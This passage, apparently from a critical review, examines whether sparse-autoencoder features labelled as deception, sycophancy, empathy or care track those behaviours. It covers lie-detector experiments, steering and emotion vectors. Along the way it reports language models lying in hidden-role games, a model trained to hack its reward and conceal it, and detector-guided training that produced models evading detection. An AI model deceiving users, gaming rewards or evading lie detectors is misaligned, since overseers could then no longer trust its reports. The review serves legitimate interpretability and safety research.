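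DeLeeuw and colleagues examined Gemma 2's activations using a published dictionary of about 16,000 automatically labelled features. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and checked which of the matching features were active when the model lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one, labelled for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

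The inactive features may still be accurate topic detectors, since "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception and a Liberal could say it truthfully. But a feature that represents the portrayal of lying should have been active, because the player is lying in the game whether or not the model itself counts as lying. The result is therefore evidence against reading these labels as more than topics.

The secrecy feature could also be a topic detector, since the prompt keeps mentioning secret loyalties and hidden roles. A simple control would give the model the same prompt but make it a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. If the feature were just as active, it would be responding to the game rather than the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no such comparison and list further controls as future work.

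They also give no activation rates, so "most" could mean just over half or nearly all. In an appendix, they describe two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", but don't explain whether this refers to the label search or the lies. They had no budget for computing and lost some of their records when a hosting service closed, and they call their findings preliminary.

### Turning the labelled features down

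For the steering experiment, they switched to Llama 3.3 70B and the version with snails and slugs, where the model leads the slugs and has to pass as a snail. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully active). The model kept claiming to be a snail, even with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either end of the scale. But they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a banana feature, so the tool worked for at least one ordinary subject.

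There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the model from lying but made its answers barely coherent. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts that had not made it lie before. Only the last exception involved a single feature whose label fits its effect.

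The contrast with bananas is less surprising given that a model can't talk about bananas without using words for them, but can lie about being a snail without using any words about deception. If the deception features were inactive during the lie, suppressing them would change nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues measured activity in Gemma but steered Llama, so their results don't show whether this happened. Steering sometimes changed the wording of the lie, and they suggest that the features affect how the model expresses deception rather than whether it deceives. But they also suggest that where steering wrecked the model's answers, it may have removed something that lying depends on, along with the ability to play.

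### A detector built from 1,598 features

Labelled features look much more useful when a classifier combines many of them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 questions to AI assistants, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They call an answer deceptive if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one says nothing unusual happened.

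Their main lie detector uses the model's raw activations, but they also built one from SAE features. They selected 1,598 features whose labels matched words on a long list, and recorded each feature's highest, lowest and average activation over the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, which computes a score from a weighted sum of these numbers.

A common measure of such a detector is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting half:

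$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{lie}}>s_{\text{honest}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{lie}}=s_{\text{honest}})$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers higher than dishonest ones. The detector built from SAE features scored 0.903 on answers from the same dataset, and the one built from raw activations scored 0.993.

A score of 0.903 is good, and it seems to conflict with the finding that the features were inactive in the hidden-role game. One explanation is that the two experiments used different dictionaries and different lies. A more general one is that features that are almost useless alone can make a good detector together.

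Suppose that each feature's activation is higher on lies than on honest answers by 0.1 standard deviations, half of what usually counts as a small difference. Suppose also that activations follow a normal distribution and that the features vary independently. If a detector adds up *n* of them, the difference between lies and honest answers grows in proportion to *n*, but the spread grows only in proportion to its square root. The sums therefore differ by $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which gives

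$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Features added together | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 340 | 0.90 |
| 1,598 | 0.998 |

Real features overlap in what they track, so adding more of them helps less than in this calculation. Some of the 1,598 may also be much better than others. But the calculation shows that a score of 0.9 is possible even if every feature is nearly useless as a lie detector on its own.

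The labels also have no influence after the features are selected. Training sets the weights from the examples, and it can give a feature labelled "deception" a zero or negative weight. The selection was loose. The search words include "Honest", "Trust", "Evidence" and "Twist", and fragments such as "Transparen", so the search presumably matched parts of words. "Valid" would then pick up a feature for form validation in computer code.

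Cundy and Gleave don't report how 1,598 randomly chosen features perform, so it is hard to credit the labels with the result. They did test whether preselected features help when labelled examples are scarce. With only 300 examples, the detector built on raw activations was still much better.

The detector may be picking up something other than deception, such as tone. In this dataset, truthful answers often admit something embarrassing and deceptive ones often reassure, so tone alone would separate many pairs. Cundy and Gleave tested their raw-activation detector on one question, about whether outside auditors had verified a company's achievements, and found evidence both for and against its detecting deception. When they changed the false claim "have been independently verified" to a true denial, the estimated probability of a lie fell from over 0.9999 to almost zero, and the same lie in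 Russian or in verse still scored above 0.999. But a lie padded with words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", scored only 0.07. The answer "Honestly, I'm not sure" scored close to zero, although the assistant had been given the facts.

Other language models wrote the answers in this dataset, and the model under study only read them, so the detector learned to recognise the portrayal of an assistant lying. Cundy and Gleave also trained models on preference data that the raw-activation detector had helped to label. Under one training method, detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies led to models that lied in most of their answers and usually escaped detection. Detectors that caught over 90% led mostly to honest models.

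### Other kinds of lie

A detector that has learned something general about deception should also work on lies unlike those in its training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained detectors on 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset and tested them on four kinds of lie from a public benchmark. They compared the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with SAE features from the same layer, using all 131,072 features regardless of label. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic regressions. The last column is for a detector trained on half the examples of one kind of lie and tested on the other half.

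| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | SAE features, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

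SAE features did about as well as raw activations, and neither did much better than guessing on three of the four tests. The results in the last column suggest that the activations contain usable information about most of these lies, though the comparison isn't exact because that detector reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Still, a detector trained on one kind of lie seems to detect other kinds poorly.

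The scores of 0.35 and 0.31 mean that the detectors tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents inventing a fact and denying dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that denials of knowledge resemble the truthful answers in the training data, which often report that something is missing or has gone wrong. The near-zero score for "Honestly, I'm not sure" would fit this explanation. Moustafa and colleagues also list the difference between training and test data as a likely contributor.

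The researchers also trained separate detectors for invented facts, omissions and exaggerations on the raw activations of a second model, Mistral Small 3.1. No single type of lie was the best training data in every case, and training on all three together never gave the best results. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences between scores mean little.

These results don't rule out a general "deception" feature, because a detector trained on 1,000 examples might not use one if other features predicted those particular lies better. But a feature tested on only one kind of lie should have a label that covers only that kind.

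### Features chosen because they differ

Researchers can also ignore the labels and select features by contrasting honest and dishonest answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements were true or false. They used three prompts, which described the model as an honest assistant, a dishonest assistant that had to assess the statement incorrectly, or, in the neutral case, just an AI assistant. On plain factual statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the dishonest one.

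The average SAE activations under the honest and neutral prompts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The activations under the dishonest prompt differed sharply from both, especially around the middle of the model. A few features were strongly active under either the honest or the dishonest prompt and nearly inactive under the other. Long and colleagues call these deception-associated features and suggest that they form a compact "honesty subspace".

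The wording of the prompts could be a simpler explanation for the difference, because only one of them contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". A feature that responds to such an instruction would show the same pattern whether or not the model obeyed. One control would be to ask for wrong answers as part of a quiz, without mentioning dishonesty. Nobody is misled in the original experiment, since the person who receives the false answer asked for it. Long and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the features changes the answers.

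An independent analysis studied concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it does so. The analysis used 3,573 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, one concealing this aim and the other confessing it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers after a strict correction for testing so many features. The exact count is uncertain because one of the five features listed as passing this correction has a p-value about six times the threshold.

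These features seem less sinister than the contrast used to select them would suggest. One is active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to". Another is active on answers that praise the question and then become vague. Both are ways of not answering, but a model might use the same phrases when it has nothing to hide, so "concealment" would be a poor label for either feature, though a fair name for the set of texts.

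The model was reading finished answers, without the questions that had prompted them, when its activations were recorded, so it wasn't concealing anything at the time. When the original Llama model, which had no training in concealment, read the same answers, the praise feature still showed half the difference, so at least that half must come from the wording. A third feature, 33404, showed a difference only in the trained model. This makes it the most interesting candidate, but the analysis doesn't describe the texts that activate it.

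DeLeeuw and colleagues also gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading. The average feature activations separated the cases in which the model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused, and the researchers read this as a sign of "ethical decision-making". But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". An order to buy shares contains quantities and a refusal usually doesn't, so these features would separate legal trades from refusals just as well.

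### The Hypocrisy Gap

Comparing a model's answer with evidence of what it knows comes closer to the ordinary idea of a lie. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried this on sycophancy, in the sense of agreeing with a user who is wrong. They first asked models neutrally whether certain claims were correct, and trained a classifier on the SAE features to separate true claims from false ones. The classifier's weights define a "truth direction". They then had a user assert a wrong answer, and asked the model to explain its reasoning and decide whether the user was right. The gap for a question $x$ is

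$$H(x)=T(x)-F(x)$$

$T(x)$ is how far the activations point in the truth direction when the model reads the correct answer in the neutral question. $F(x)$ is the same measure averaged over the explanation the model writes for the user. Both are rescaled to be comparable. A large gap between them is supposed to mean that the model recognises the truth but argues for something else.

The gap picked out the sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B. The interval for Qwen, from 0.49 to 0.61, includes 0.5, the score expected by chance. Shiromani and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline computed from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible verdicts, which scored between 0.42 and 0.50. This comparison overstates the gap's advantage, because a baseline that scores below 0.5 can be improved by reversing its ranking.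 For Qwen, reversing the baseline raises its score from 0.45 to 0.55, the same as the gap's. For Gemma, the gap still does better, at 0.73 against 0.58 for the reversed baseline.

Even the Gemma result doesn't establish hypocrisy. When a model agrees with a mistaken user, it writes an explanation supporting a false claim, and its activations may point away from "true" just because that text is false. A model that the user had really persuaded would write much the same explanation. Shiromani and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis on cases where their classifier indicated that the model knew the truth. But that classification was based on the neutral question, before the user had said anything, so the user could still have persuaded the model afterwards. The researchers caution that "internal belief" is only shorthand for alignment with a learned direction, which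 may reflect the wording of their prompts.

### When is a false statement a lie?

All these experiments need examples correctly labelled as lies or honest statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for the most worrying kind of deception, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a statement counts as strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and very different beliefs and goals can produce the same sentence.

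In an invented example, a model that looks after a company's computers writes "The backup finished last night", although it failed. The explanations and tests follow the distinctions that Smith and colleagues draw.

| Why the model wrote it | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| It misread the log | It corrects itself when someone points to the right line |
| It is playing a careless technician in a story | It drops the claim when the user ends the story |
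| Its instructions said that the backup had finished, and it accepted this | It makes the same claim, and acts on it, whatever the user asks |
| Training rewarded reassuring reports | It says the same to a user who has obviously seen the failure |
| It wants the user not to find out | It changes its story according to what the user can check |

The fourth row corresponds to their example of a dog that whines at the door to be let out, although it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have a theory about what its owner believes, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Habit is the better explanation if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

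These ambiguities affect the data behind the results above. In one of the benchmark's tests, a user says that the right answer to a question about viruses would help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter as the answer. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this test on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The answer is false, but a model that says this is not really trying to deceive. In an experiment modelled on another of the tests, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was so hard to convince otherwise that they think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. A detector that stays inactive in such a case may be right, even though the benchmark would count it as a miss.

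The main problem with the hidden-role game is that lying in it is role-play. DeLeeuw and colleagues told their models to play to win, so a lie in the game is like a bluff at cards, which isn't dishonest towards the dealer. They accept that this rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. Models may also recognise such set-ups as artificial. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the prompts from a well-known honesty test and asked who had probably written them, it often said an AI safety researcher had. In one scenario from that test, where a secret agent has to reassure the President about a security breach, it answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice.

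Researchers could aim for a simpler target, statements that the model knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it knows and decide how to treat fiction. They could also use the model's written reasoning, since current models often write out a plan to deceive. However, a detector trained on such cases might learn to recognise only explicit mentions of deception, and would then fail on a model that didn't write out its plan. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that take actions, because their actions can contradict their statements. If the model in the example reported that a backup was finished and then started a new one without saying so, that would be better evidence of what it knew than its answer to any further question.

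Even better examples might not lead to a deception feature. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any component that represents this tactic. Smith and colleagues use this example to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. They expect the simpler, habitual kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms, and say experiments are needed to show whether strategic deception has a common one.

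## Features labelled as sycophancy, empathy or care

Sycophancy, like deception, may have no single mechanism. People use the word for flattery, for agreeing with a user's mistake and for echoing a user's political opinions. "Care" and "empathy" are just as broad. If a model uses separate mechanisms for behaviours that share a name, a feature that tracks one of them reveals little about the others.

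### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated three behaviours using questions that the model answered reliably. When asked neutrally, the model had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and assign the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of any other. A user then stated a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asked for the model's view. The paper counted repeating the user's claim as sycophantic agreement if the claim was false and as genuine agreement if it was true. It counted an exaggerated compliment to the user as sycophantic praise, whether or not the answer was right.

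The direction for each behaviour was the average activation over answers that showed it minus the average over answers that didn't, a method that doesn't need an SAE. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

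The researchers then added each direction to the activations, one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average changes across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
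| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering along each direction mainly changed the behaviour it corresponded to. The effects were much smaller on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with 49.8% of the false claims before steering. Steering along the sycophantic agreement direction could raise this figure to 52.7% or lower it to 45.3%, while the praise direction changed it by only 0.2 percentage points.

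The separation between praise and agreement is convincing. It is less clear that sycophantic agreement has a mechanism of its own, because two more general signals could produce the same results. Suppose the activations contain one signal, of strength $A$, for whether the answer agrees with the user, and a perpendicular one, of strength $T$, for whether the answer is true. If agreeing and disagreeing, true and false answers are all equally common, the method gives directions proportional to

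$$\text{sycophantic agreement}: (A,\,-T)\qquad \text{genuine agreement}: (A,\,T)$$

and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{A^2-T^2}{A^2+T^2}$$

This is close to 1 when $T$ is tiny and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. A fall from 0.99 to 0.07 only requires the truth signal to grow from about 7% to about 93% of the strength of the agreement signal.

The selective steering also follows from this picture. Adding $(A,-T)$ pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes make it more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they work against each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues' account, this picture does not involve a single overactive agreement feature. But under it, "sycophantic agreement" would name a combination of two signals, neither of which is sycophantic.

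The word "sycophantic" in "sycophantic praise" also comes from the set-up, and the direction could track compliments of any kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't try to judge whether praise is deserved, because no objective standard exists. They introduce the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, which makes it plainly excessive to call the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

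These results come from other models and don't involve SAE features, so they don't show what the "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does. But they do mean we can't assume the feature has anything to do with giving in to a user's false belief. A model could stop flattering people and still agree with their mistakes as often as before.

### Features that grow with flattery

A study of SAE features shows the same gap, although its conclusion understates it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) started with neutral answers to opinion questions from users who describe themselves. They had a model rewrite each answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels from contempt to worship. They then kept the Llama 3.1 8B features whose average activation never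 fell at any step from neutral towards either extreme.

Many of these features already had automatic labels unrelated to sycophancy, so the researchers produced new labels from their own texts.

| Original label | Revised label |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of victims trembling with fear in exploitative situations | Sycophantic trembling, expressing exaggerated awe or subservience |
| Instructions for oral or throat care involving liquids or lozenges | Praise that describes output as sweet or flowing like nectar |
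| Technical discussions of icons in programming contexts | Sycophantic elevation of individuals to iconic or legendary status |
| Spanish feminine articles before nouns describing women | Sycophantic, hyperbolic praise directed at female subjects |

The new labels fit the new texts, in which the model writes that it trembles "at mere mention of your noble name", and the old labels presumably fitted ordinary text. The simplest description of the first feature is that it responds to trembling, whether from fear or awe. It will look like a sycophancy feature to anyone who sees it only in grovelling letters, just as the "coff" feature looked like a coffee detector.

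To check what the selected features track, Bohacek and colleagues had a language model score 175 answers from 0 to 4 on seven attributes. They correlated the scores for each attribute with the features' total activation, then repeated this for random sets of other features.

| Attribute | Correlation, selected features | Average correlation, random features | Range of the attribute's average score across levels |
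|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 | 4.00 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 | 0.18 | 4.00 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 | 4.00 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 | 2.40 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Belief conformity | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| Failure to correct | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The first five correlations are statistically significant. The last two are not, and they are lower than the averages for random features. Yet these two attributes come closest to the paper's definition of sycophancy, which is tailoring answers to a user's preferences at the expense of accuracy.

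The result for failure to correct is weak evidence. Opinion questions seldom contain a factual error to correct, so the answers hardly varied on this measure. Belief conformity varied more. It averaged 1.68 at the first sycophantic level and fell to 0.96 at the next two, while flattery stayed at the maximum of 4. The rewriting made answers more extravagant without making them agree more, so features chosen because they track the rewriting are tracking extravagance.

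Bohacek and colleagues conclude that their features track sycophancy itself "rather than surface confounds". They make a good case against length as a confound, since the neutral answers were the longest, but not against tone. They name politeness and positivity as possible confounds, but also count both as attributes of sycophancy. Positive sentiment rose almost in step with flattery, so a feature for cheerful writing would pass the test. Outperforming random features doesn't rule this out either. Adding cheerful answers that don't flatter the user and curt answers that endorse a false claim would help separate the possibilities.

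A classifier based on the selected features sorted answers into contemptuous, neutral and sycophantic with 98.3% accuracy, but the extremes differ so much that tone alone might be enough to tell them apart. "Extravagant praise" would describe most of these features better than "sycophancy". Setting features to zero lowered a score for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing to 0.33, the same as the most effective written instruction against sycophancy.

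### Agreeing with a claim the model registers as false

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied agreement with false beliefs by examining attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Pandey ranked the heads of twelve open-weight models by how much their output differed between prompts in which a user gives a wrong answer and prompts in which the user gives the right one. A second ranking used what Pandey calls the lying contrast, which compares false statements with true ones outside any such conversation. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, including 13 of the top 15 in Gemma 2 2B.

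Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help keep the model from agreeing with wrong claims, although it can judge facts without them. The accuracy check is uninformative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after silencing, about what guessing would give on true-or-false questions.

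The two rankings measure less than the words "sycophancy" and "lying" suggest. Both compare text containing a false claim with text containing a true one, regardless of whether the model gives in or lies, so heads that register errors would appear in both. A control supports this reading. When Pandey replaced the lying contrast with a question-answering task that still compared correct with incorrect answers, the overlap remained 13 of 15, but without that comparison it fell to 5. Pandey states that "lying" here means only a signal that separates true from false assertions, with no claim about intent. A name such as "false-claim heads" would be harder to misread.

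Pandey also ranked the heads in seven models when the models were instructed to assert something untrue, and 25% to 74% of the top heads matched those for sycophancy. This overlap would fit the two-signal picture, in which a general signal for falsehood contributes to sycophantic agreement.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the model detects the error even when it agrees with the user. Averages over prompts can't establish this alone, because Gemma resisted 72% of the false claims, and the signal could be strong in those cases but faint in the 28% where it agreed. If the claim is right, failure to detect the error can't explain the agreement. Other explanations remain, such as a habit that training rewarded or a tendency to treat users as better informed.

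The heads also remain when sycophancy becomes rarer. Meta made Llama 3.3 70B by giving Llama 3.1 70B new post-training. The newer model was sycophantic about a tenth as often, but the two contrasts still shared most of their top heads. Finding a "sycophancy circuit" in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model is sycophantic.

In five models, many of the heads involved in agreeing with factual errors were also involved in agreeing with opinions, but they wrote in nearly perpendicular directions for the two. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that this separation depends on the model. They wrote conversations in which an assistant corrects a false claim, or stays neutral about an opinion, and the user then pushes back. They trained a classifier to recognise giving in on facts and tested it on opinions.

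The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.91 on facts to 0.61 on opinions in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B. The steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of −0.11 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. Baez and colleagues caution that unnoticed differences between their datasets could affect the results. Still, one label might reasonably cover both behaviours in Gemma but mislead in Llama, so researchers need to test a label again before applying it to another model.

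### "Care" as a subject

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these categories in 14 models and for matching SAE features in four of them.

The researchers began with about 200 one-sentence scenes for each category. The care scenes mostly show a lack of care. In one, a boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. To get a direction for care, the researchers subtracted the average activation on breaches of ordinary social convention from the average on the care scenes. At every fourth layer, they took the ten SAE features whose directions were closest to it. GPT-5.1 labelled these features from web passages and assigned a moral foundation only if the passages strongly supported one. Five people who knew moral foundations theory checked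 the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the features labelled as care include ones for atrocities, pollution, the filtering of harmful websites, and health advice such as how to prevent cavities in children. A passage for the atrocity feature describes maggots eating a rabbit alive. These subjects all involve harm or protection from harm, so "care" is a defensible name for their shared topic. But nobody in the rabbit passage has to care about the rabbit, and the feature could be just as active in a text whose writer enjoys its suffering.

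Labels can also be inconsistent within a paper. The paper's discussion gives feature 90260 in layer 19 as an example of a care feature that tracks emotional distress, but its table of features lists the same number under authority, with a label about organisational management systems.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the models' answers by steering the models during a questionnaire on moral foundations. They calculated each rating from the probabilities of the answer options. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell steadily as the steering strength increased. The ten SAE features closest to a direction, added together, had a larger effect than the direction itself in 17 of 20 cases.

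This is good evidence that the directions affect how models rate moral statements. We can learn little from it about individual labels, because the researchers steered with ten features at a time. A direction that raised every rating would also count as a success if they looked only at the matching score. A second questionnaire, on general values, partly addresses this problem because Yu and colleagues corrected for a tendency to give high or low ratings. When they steered from authority towards care, the six values they expected to change moved as predicted in about 76% of cases. But models moved in the expected political direction in only 4 of 14 cases.

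Yu and colleagues describe this as control over moral behaviour, but the behaviour they measured was the model's questionnaire ratings. A model that rates compassion 5 instead of 4 may not treat a distressed user any differently.

### Starting with the word

Researchers name most SAE features after looking at the passages that activate them. Anthropic's researchers reversed this order in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. For each word, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one vector for each word.

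They then tested the vectors on situations that don't name the emotion. In one test they changed only the number in a sentence about how much Tylenol the user had taken, and the emotion vectors' activity changed as the dose became dangerous. This shows that the vectors don't respond only to emotional vocabulary.

The vector closest to "empathy" or "care" is "loving". Sofroniew and colleagues measured it just before Claude replied to twelve users, who mentioned such things as a dead dog, an eviction notice, a burglar at the door and a child's first steps. It was active in all twelve cases, which they say is consistent with a tendency to give empathetic replies. This measurement is better evidence of how Claude behaves than a list of passages from films, because it was taken when Claude was about to answer.

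The vector could also reflect the warm wording of the upcoming reply, or the personal nature of all twelve messages. Taking the same measurement before replies about spreadsheets and tax forms would help test the second explanation. A harder comparison would use distressed users for whom the most helpful reply is a blunt one. If "loving" were active only before affectionate-sounding replies, it would track tone more than concern for the user.

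Steering with emotion vectors also changed how sycophantic the model was, but the model became harsher as it became less sycophantic. This complicates any moral label, because if the same adjustment makes a model both kinder and more inclined to flatter, "warmth" and "sycophancy" may be two judgements of one change. Which is fair depends on what the user needed to hear.

Choosing the word before finding the vector solves some problems. Researchers can't adjust the name to suit the passages they find, and they can't pick a few striking features out of millions, because every word on the list gets a vector. They also state in advance what should activate the vector, so a test can show that the label is wrong.

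But this method produces a vector for any word, including words that cover several different behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Nora Belrose showing that if the examples mix several behaviours, the difference in means still overlaps with the direction for each of them. A vector for "sycophancy" could therefore increase both flattery and agreement with errors, even in a model that represents them separately, so successful steering doesn't show that the word names a single behaviour.

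The stories also portray characters, so the vectors start out as representations of how somebody in a text feels. Sofroniew and colleagues find that the vectors influence Claude's own replies, and call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions", without implying that Claude feels anything. They also report that the vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, rather than keeping a lasting record of any one person's emotional state, including the assistant's. The model can retrieve who felt what from earlier tokens. An active "loving" vector before a comforting reply could therefore reflect the user's love for the dog, the tone of the coming sentence or the attitude of the assistant character, and only the last of these could be a motive for comforting the user.

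## What steering a labelled feature shows

Researchers usually defend a doubtful label by steering. If increasing the activation of a feature labelled "sycophantic praise" makes a model flatter people, the label seems justified. This argument is reasonable because the label was based on passages that activate the feature, yet it correctly predicted the feature's effect on the model's output. How strongly the result supports a moral word depends on what steering changes inside the model, and by how much.

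### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping a feature to a chosen value. They split the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the part that the reconstruction misses. In the reconstruction, they change one feature's activation from $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ to a fixed number $c$ and leave the other features alone. Then they add the missing part back. The later layers of the model receive

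$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of one direction to the original vector. Templeton and colleagues generally do this at every token, including those in the user's message, so clamping affects how the model processes the question as well as how it answers.

They give $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 8 and the feature is inactive on a token, clamping it to 5× adds 40 times the feature's direction, though the training data never added more than 8 times that direction.

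Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results, and mostly tried values between −10× and 10×. A negative value subtracts the feature's direction, which its normal activity never does. At extreme values, such as 100×, the model tends to produce nonsense, for example repeating one token indefinitely. The researchers suspect that they have to exaggerate a single feature because it is normally active alongside several related ones, which clamping leaves unchanged.

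### Praise, honesty and dilemmas in Claude 3 Sonnet

| Feature | Clamped to | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5× | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2× | Revealed a word that the user had told it to forget, and explained that it cannot forget |
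| Openness and honesty | Not stated | Answered the same request accurately |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

The flattery is predictable from the label. The results for the forgotten word are harder to interpret, because two features with quite different labels both led to an honest answer. If that answer is evidence for the label "openness and honesty", it is equally good evidence for labelling the dilemma feature "honesty", even though the passages that activate that feature show people facing a dilemma. Perhaps many different changes would have stopped Claude from giving its false answer. Clamping a few unrelated features on the same prompt, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would help to test this, but Templeton and colleagues report no such control.

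The researchers tested the code error feature more fully. When they raised it on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they lowered it on a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. In one case Claude also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt. The effects of both raising and lowering the feature matched its label, and anyone can check the results against the code. A comparable test of "sycophantic praise" would lower the feature in conversations where Claude already flatters the user. If the label is right, this should remove the flattery but leave deserved praise.

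### Why flattery on demand is weak evidence about ordinary flattery

Templeton and colleagues note that the result for the hatred feature doesn't mean that Claude would say racist things in normal operation. Clamping, they write, might amount to "forcing the model to do something it's been trained to strongly resist". The same caution applies to the result for flattery.

Let $\mathbf{g}$ describe how the model's preference for a flattering next word over a neutral one changes as the activation vector changes. (It is the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores.) For small changes, the feature's contribution during normal operation and the effect of clamping it are roughly

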